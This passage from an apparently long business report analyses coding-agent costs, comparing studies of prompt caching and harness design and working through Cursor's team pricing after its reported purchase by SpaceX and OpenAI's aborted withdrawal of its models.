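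Caching saved about 80% on GPT-5.2, 78% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% on GPT-4o and 41% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures use one selected method for each model, and the least effective method on Gemini saved 28%. The study didn't measure answer quality, but caching doesn't change the model's input, so there is little reason to expect worse answers.

Most companies with coding agents already get the saving from caching. In imec's test, all three harnesses read 94–97% of their input from the cache. A company could save 41–80% only if its current setup doesn't cache at all, for example because of a badly configured proxy.

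The study's advice on what to cache doesn't suit long coding jobs either. Lumer and colleagues recommend caching only the fixed instructions, which made up most of the repeated text in their sessions, but in the earlier 50-step job most of it is the conversation. Caching only the starting context would cut that job's input cost from $14.03 to about $11.38, while caching everything would cut it to $1.85.

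An update to a harness can also wipe out the saving. During imec's test, a new version of Claude Code broke caching, and the share of input read from the cache fell from about 97% to 30%. Until Anthropic fixed it, the same input would have cost about six times as much at Claude Sonnet 4's list prices.

### Does the value lie in the harness?

Tunguz, an investor, cites the caching study in arguing that much of an agent's value comes from its harness. His best evidence on quality is a test by the security company Endor Labs. His *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* reports that GPT-5.5 wrote working code 61.5% of the time in OpenAI's Codex and 87.2% of the time in Cursor. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 87.2% of the time in Claude Code and 91.1% of the time in Cursor.

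The gap for Opus is small enough to be chance. The gap for GPT-5.5 is probably too large for that, but poor integration with the benchmark could still explain it. Liu and Han cite another study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a basic connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

The main results vary widely in what they changed and what happened to quality:

| Test | Who ran it | Tasks | What changed | Saving | Was quality held constant? |
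|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon University | Seven business tasks, two of them coding | Model and harness | 96% on average | On four tasks; average accuracy fell from 90% to 80% |
| Gaba and colleagues | Databricks, which sells tools for switching models and harnesses | Coding, on its own software | Model only | 34% | Yes |
| Gaba and colleagues | Databricks | Coding, on its own software | Harness only | Over 50% in some cases | Yes |
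| imec | A research centre | 64 coding tasks | Harness only | About 10% or 50%, depending on the model | Roughly |
| Liu and Han | Shandong University | Coding | Harness only | 3–75%, depending on the model | Usually |
| Ali and colleagues | Writer, which sells the harness | 22 office tasks | Harness only | 41% | On average, but not for every model |
| Ali and colleagues | Writer | 22 office tasks | Model only | Up to 36% | No, the cheapest model scored lower |
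| Lumer and colleagues | PwC | Web research | Caching switched on | 41–80% | Not measured |

These results contradict the stronger claim by Codestrap's chief executive that the value "has nothing to do with the model". The only saving above 90% comes from a test that, like the Brainly pilot, changed the model.

In the Carnegie Mellon test, the whole saving came from the cheaper model. In the same general harness, Gemini cost $1.735 per case on average and Gemma cost $0.043, or 98% less. Adapting the harness raised Gemma's cost to $0.071 but made the model good enough to use.

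A weaker form of the claim holds up well. For a company with narrow, repetitive work, the harness can determine whether a cheap model is usable, and Gemma's jump from 31% to 80% is worth far more than the extra three cents. For strong models on ordinary coding tasks, the harness mainly affects cost, and sometimes it doesn't affect cost either.

How much a company should invest in its harness also depends on model prices. Drew Breunig, whom Willison quoted in August, wrote that improving a harness used to feel silly because a new model would soon arrive at the same price or less and cover up most of the problems. Then Claude Fable arrived, and it was so expensive that people began to think about which work needed it. A harness that lets a company use an adequate model becomes valuable when the best model costs many times as much.

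Yang and colleagues didn't test Gemini in an adapted harness, which would have shown how much a company could save while keeping its frontier model. If Gemini's cost fell by the 41% that Writer reports, the average case would cost about $1.02, still 14 times as much as on Gemma.

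## What has Cursor charged since SpaceX bought it?

Since October 2026, Cursor has charged new teams from $30 per user a month, $10 less than before, but that price no longer includes any use of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Teams that mostly use Cursor's own models pay less under the new plan, while those that mostly use Claude probably pay a little more. Existing teams can keep their old seats.

### How the purchase changes Cursor's costs

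In April 2026, SpaceX took an option to buy Cursor. In June it agreed to pay $60 billion in shares, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), and it completed the purchase on 14 August.

Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which has its own models and data centres. When a programmer uses Claude in Cursor, Cursor pays Anthropic a price that has to help cover Anthropic's research as well as its computing. SpaceX can run its own Grok model, as well as Composer, on its own chips, so the extra cost of each use is mainly electricity and chip time.

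Chip time isn't free, though, because SpaceX can rent it out. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says that Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. While a chip runs Grok for Cursor's customers, SpaceX can't rent it to Anthropic. The purchase therefore saves the most money when SpaceX has chips that nobody else is renting.

### OpenAI's plan to withdraw

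On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor. It proposed to stop on 12 November, which gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed. The contract also limited how long OpenAI had to cancel after Cursor changed owners.

OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It said Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), Musk's admission concerned distillation, the use of one model's output to train another. OpenAI, which was about to release its next model,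 Astra, also said it would give Cursor no new models during the notice period.

The worry about distillation is reasonable, since a coding tool handles a lot of its suppliers' output. But OpenAI also competes with Cursor, and the alternatives it recommended to Cursor's users included its own Codex extension.

Michael Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were talking. Engadget reported this as 5% of customers, but the share of customers who sometimes use a GPT model may be much higher. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

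Brown's promise probably mattered more to Cursor than OpenAI's threat, and Cursor couldn't have counted on it. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, another coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

Customers who wanted to keep using GPT models could have entered their own OpenAI key, but only for chats and agents running on their own computers. OpenAI warned that a key would not work with Cursor's automatic choice of model, its command-line tool or its cloud agents. Companies would still have owed Cursor its surcharge on most GPT models.

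### What happened on 12 November

OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access to its models. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new end date (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026). Cursor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

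OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections around the use of its models and their output, but gave no details. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms either, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). TechCrunch guessed, according to Clubic, that OpenAI changed its mind because it wanted more revenue before going public and because SpaceX hoped to rent it computing power. Neither OpenAI nor SpaceX has confirmed this.

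For three months, a company renewing with Cursor couldn't know whether GPT models would be available throughout its contract. Even on 1 December, Cursor's public list of models contained none from OpenAI, according to *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German site about AI at work.

SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build the day before. The prices date from October and did not change with the name.

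### The X Subscription

On 12 October SpaceX combined Cursor, the Grok chatbot and the paid version of the social network X into a single plan, The X Subscription. Companies can buy three kinds of paid seat and mix them within a team. The more expensive seats include more use of Cursor's own models, currently Composer 2.5 and three versions of Grok:

| Seat | Price per user per month | Weekly allowance, compared with Premium | Price per Premium-sized allowance |
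|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $30 | 1 | $30.00 |
| Super | $100 | 3.75 times | $26.67 |
| Ultra | $200 | 12.5 times | $16.00 |

Cursor doesn't publish the size of the Premium allowance, so the table shows only how the seats compare. These ratios may have changed. Engadget's *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription* (2026) reported at the launch that Ultra included 20 times as much usage as Plus, an $8 plan for individuals. Cursor's *Pricing and plans* now lists Ultra as including 50 times as much.

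The allowance covers Grok's other apps as well as programming. It resets weekly instead of monthly, and any unused portion doesn't carry over. This suits steady users better than people who do most of their work just before a release.

None of the seats includes other companies' models. A team pays for these from the first request, at list price plus Cursor's surcharge on all but the cheapest models. Payment comes from a shared prepaid balance. If the balance runs out, work on Claude stops until an administrator adds credit, unless the team has turned on automatic top-ups. On the old seats, Cursor allowed extra usage by default and billed for it afterwards. The new system is therefore less likely to produce a surprise bill but more likely to interrupt work. Credit currently expires a year after purchase, according to Cursor's *Usage and limits*.

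Teams that signed up before October can keep their $40 and $120 seats and add more of them. They can also switch to the new plan, but Cursor describes the switch as permanent, and Cornelißen notes that Cursor's support staff can't reverse it.

### Two teams of ten

Suppose two teams of ten programmers are deciding whether to switch from the old $40 seats to the new $30 ones. Each programmer gives an agent 40 average tasks a month, as in the earlier comparison with Claude Code. Programmers on the first team each run 38 tasks on Composer and 2 on Claude, while those on the second each run 4 on Composer and 36 on Claude.

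A Claude task costs $2.90, including the surcharge. Suppose also that the Composer tasks fit within either seat's allowance, and that the old seat includes $20 a month for other companies' models, the same amount as its whole allowance before July 2026.

| Monthly cost for ten people | Old $40 seats | New $30 seats |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly Composer** | | |
| Seats | $400 | $300 |
| Claude use not covered by the seats | $0 | $58 |
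| Total | $400 | $358 |
| **Mostly Claude** | | |
| Seats | $400 | $300 |
| Claude use not covered by the seats | $844 | $1,044 |
| Total | $1,244 | $1,344 |

The Composer team would save $42 a month by switching, or about 10%. The Claude team would pay $100 more, or 8%.

The extra cost to the Claude team depends on the size of the old allowance, which is unpublished. Let *P* be the monthly value of that allowance for one user, and let *x* be the value of her Claude use, where *x* is more than *P*. The old seat costs 40 + *x* − *P* and the new one costs 30 + *x*, so the new seat costs more by:

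*P* − 10

The price difference doesn't depend on exactly how much she uses Claude. If the old allowance is worth $20, she pays $10 more on the new seat, and if it is worth $40, she pays $30 more. If Cursor quietly cut it to less than $10 when it split the allowance in July, the new seat is cheaper even for her. A Cursor employee said in fan.zhang's forum thread that the July change increased the total allowance, but the total includes Composer and Grok, so the part for Claude could still have shrunk.

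The new seat saves money for anyone who uses less than $10 of Claude a month, about three average tasks. A team that uses more is probably better off keeping its old seats, especially since it can't change back once it switches.

### How far the allowance for Cursor's own models goes

Cursor also hasn't published the size of the Composer and Grok allowances for either the old seats or the new ones. The five-person team recorded 17 million tokens as 10% of the allowance. At that rate, the old seat would cover about 170 million tokens a month, or 41 average tasks, so the Composer team's 38 tasks would only just fit.

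Cornelißen reports that SpaceX promises at least twice as much coding with these models as on the comparable old plan. That would be roughly 80 tasks a month, or 20 a week. A programmer who ran 30 Composer tasks in the week before a release would pay about a dollar each for ten of them.

This estimate is rough because it rests on one customer's reading, and the allowance runs down faster on some models than on others. Cursor had already doubled the old allowance in the summer, according to a reply in the forum thread *Now Available 2x Included Usage*. It isn't clear whether the customer took the reading before or after that, or whether SpaceX's promise counts from the doubled amount.

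Once the allowance runs out, Grok isn't especially cheap for agents. In Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, Grok's standard rate is $2 per million input tokens, less than the $3 that Anthropic charges for Claude Sonnet 4. But a cached token costs $0.50 per million on Grok and $0.30 on Sonnet 4, and agents mostly read cached tokens. The input for the earlier 50-step job compares like this:

| Model | Input cost of the 50-step job in Cursor |
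|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.99 |
| Grok | $2.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without the surcharge | $1.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with the surcharge | $3.02 |

Companies pay less for Grok than for Sonnet 4 only because of the surcharge. If the allowance runs down in proportion to these prices, it would cover less than half as many tasks on Grok as on Composer.

### Does the cheaper seat reverse the price increases?

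For most of the companies that complained in July, it probably doesn't. A fivefold quote could result from programmers using about $180 of models a month each, and taking $10 off the seat price does little about that. The effect on a typical user depends on which models she is willing to use. The table below uses the median and mean monthly spending in Jellyfish's data and, for simplicity, leaves out the surcharge:

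| Monthly use, at Claude's list prices | Mid-2025, paying by the request | From September 2025, on Claude | New $30 seat, on Claude | New $30 seat, on Composer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $81 (median) | $40 | $101 | $111 | $30 |
| $248 (mean) | $40 | $268 | $278 | about $85 |

The last column assumes that Composer needs as many tokens as Claude for the same work, and that the seat covers about 80 tasks a month. The mean user would run about 134 tasks, so she would pay roughly a dollar each for the 54 that the seat doesn't cover.

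If the median user is happy with Composer, she now costs her company less than she did in mid-2025. The mean user would cost about twice as much as in 2025 even if she stopped using Claude. Anyone who stays with Claude pays slightly more than under the September 2025 terms.

The new plan therefore moves costs onto people who use other companies' models, and it may leave Cursor better off despite the lower price. Under the September 2025 terms, when a programmer spent her whole $20 allowance on Claude, Cursor had to pay Anthropic for it. If Cursor paid close to list price, it had about $20 of her $40 left for everything else. On the new seat, Cursor keeps the full $30 and her company pays for Claude. Cursor has to provide more Composer and Grok in return, but it can run those on SpaceX's own chips.

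SpaceX could fairly say that the new plan charges people for what they use. A programmer who never used Claude used to pay for an allowance she didn't need. Claude's price is also easier to check now, because companies pay a published rate from the first request instead of using up an allowance of unknown size.

Individuals lost more than teams. The old $20 Pro plan included $20 a month for other companies' models, according to the customer with the five-person team. The closest new plan costs $30 and includes none, so a new subscriber who uses $20 of Claude a month pays $50 instead of $20. New individual subscribers still avoid the surcharge. That customer's team had decided to buy individual plans, but a small team that does so now no longer gets $20 of Claude included.

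### Large companies' contracts

The published prices don't show what SpaceX charges large companies, because Cursor still lists the price of an Enterprise contract only as "Custom".

Sanofi, Druva, Priceline and the IT consulting firm received their renewal quotes before SpaceX completed the purchase, so those quotes don't show whether the new owner is asking for more or less. SpaceX can better afford to discount Composer and Grok than Cursor could on its own, and it has a reason to if it wants companies to use them. But Cursor left out Enterprise customers when it doubled the allowance for its own models in the summer.
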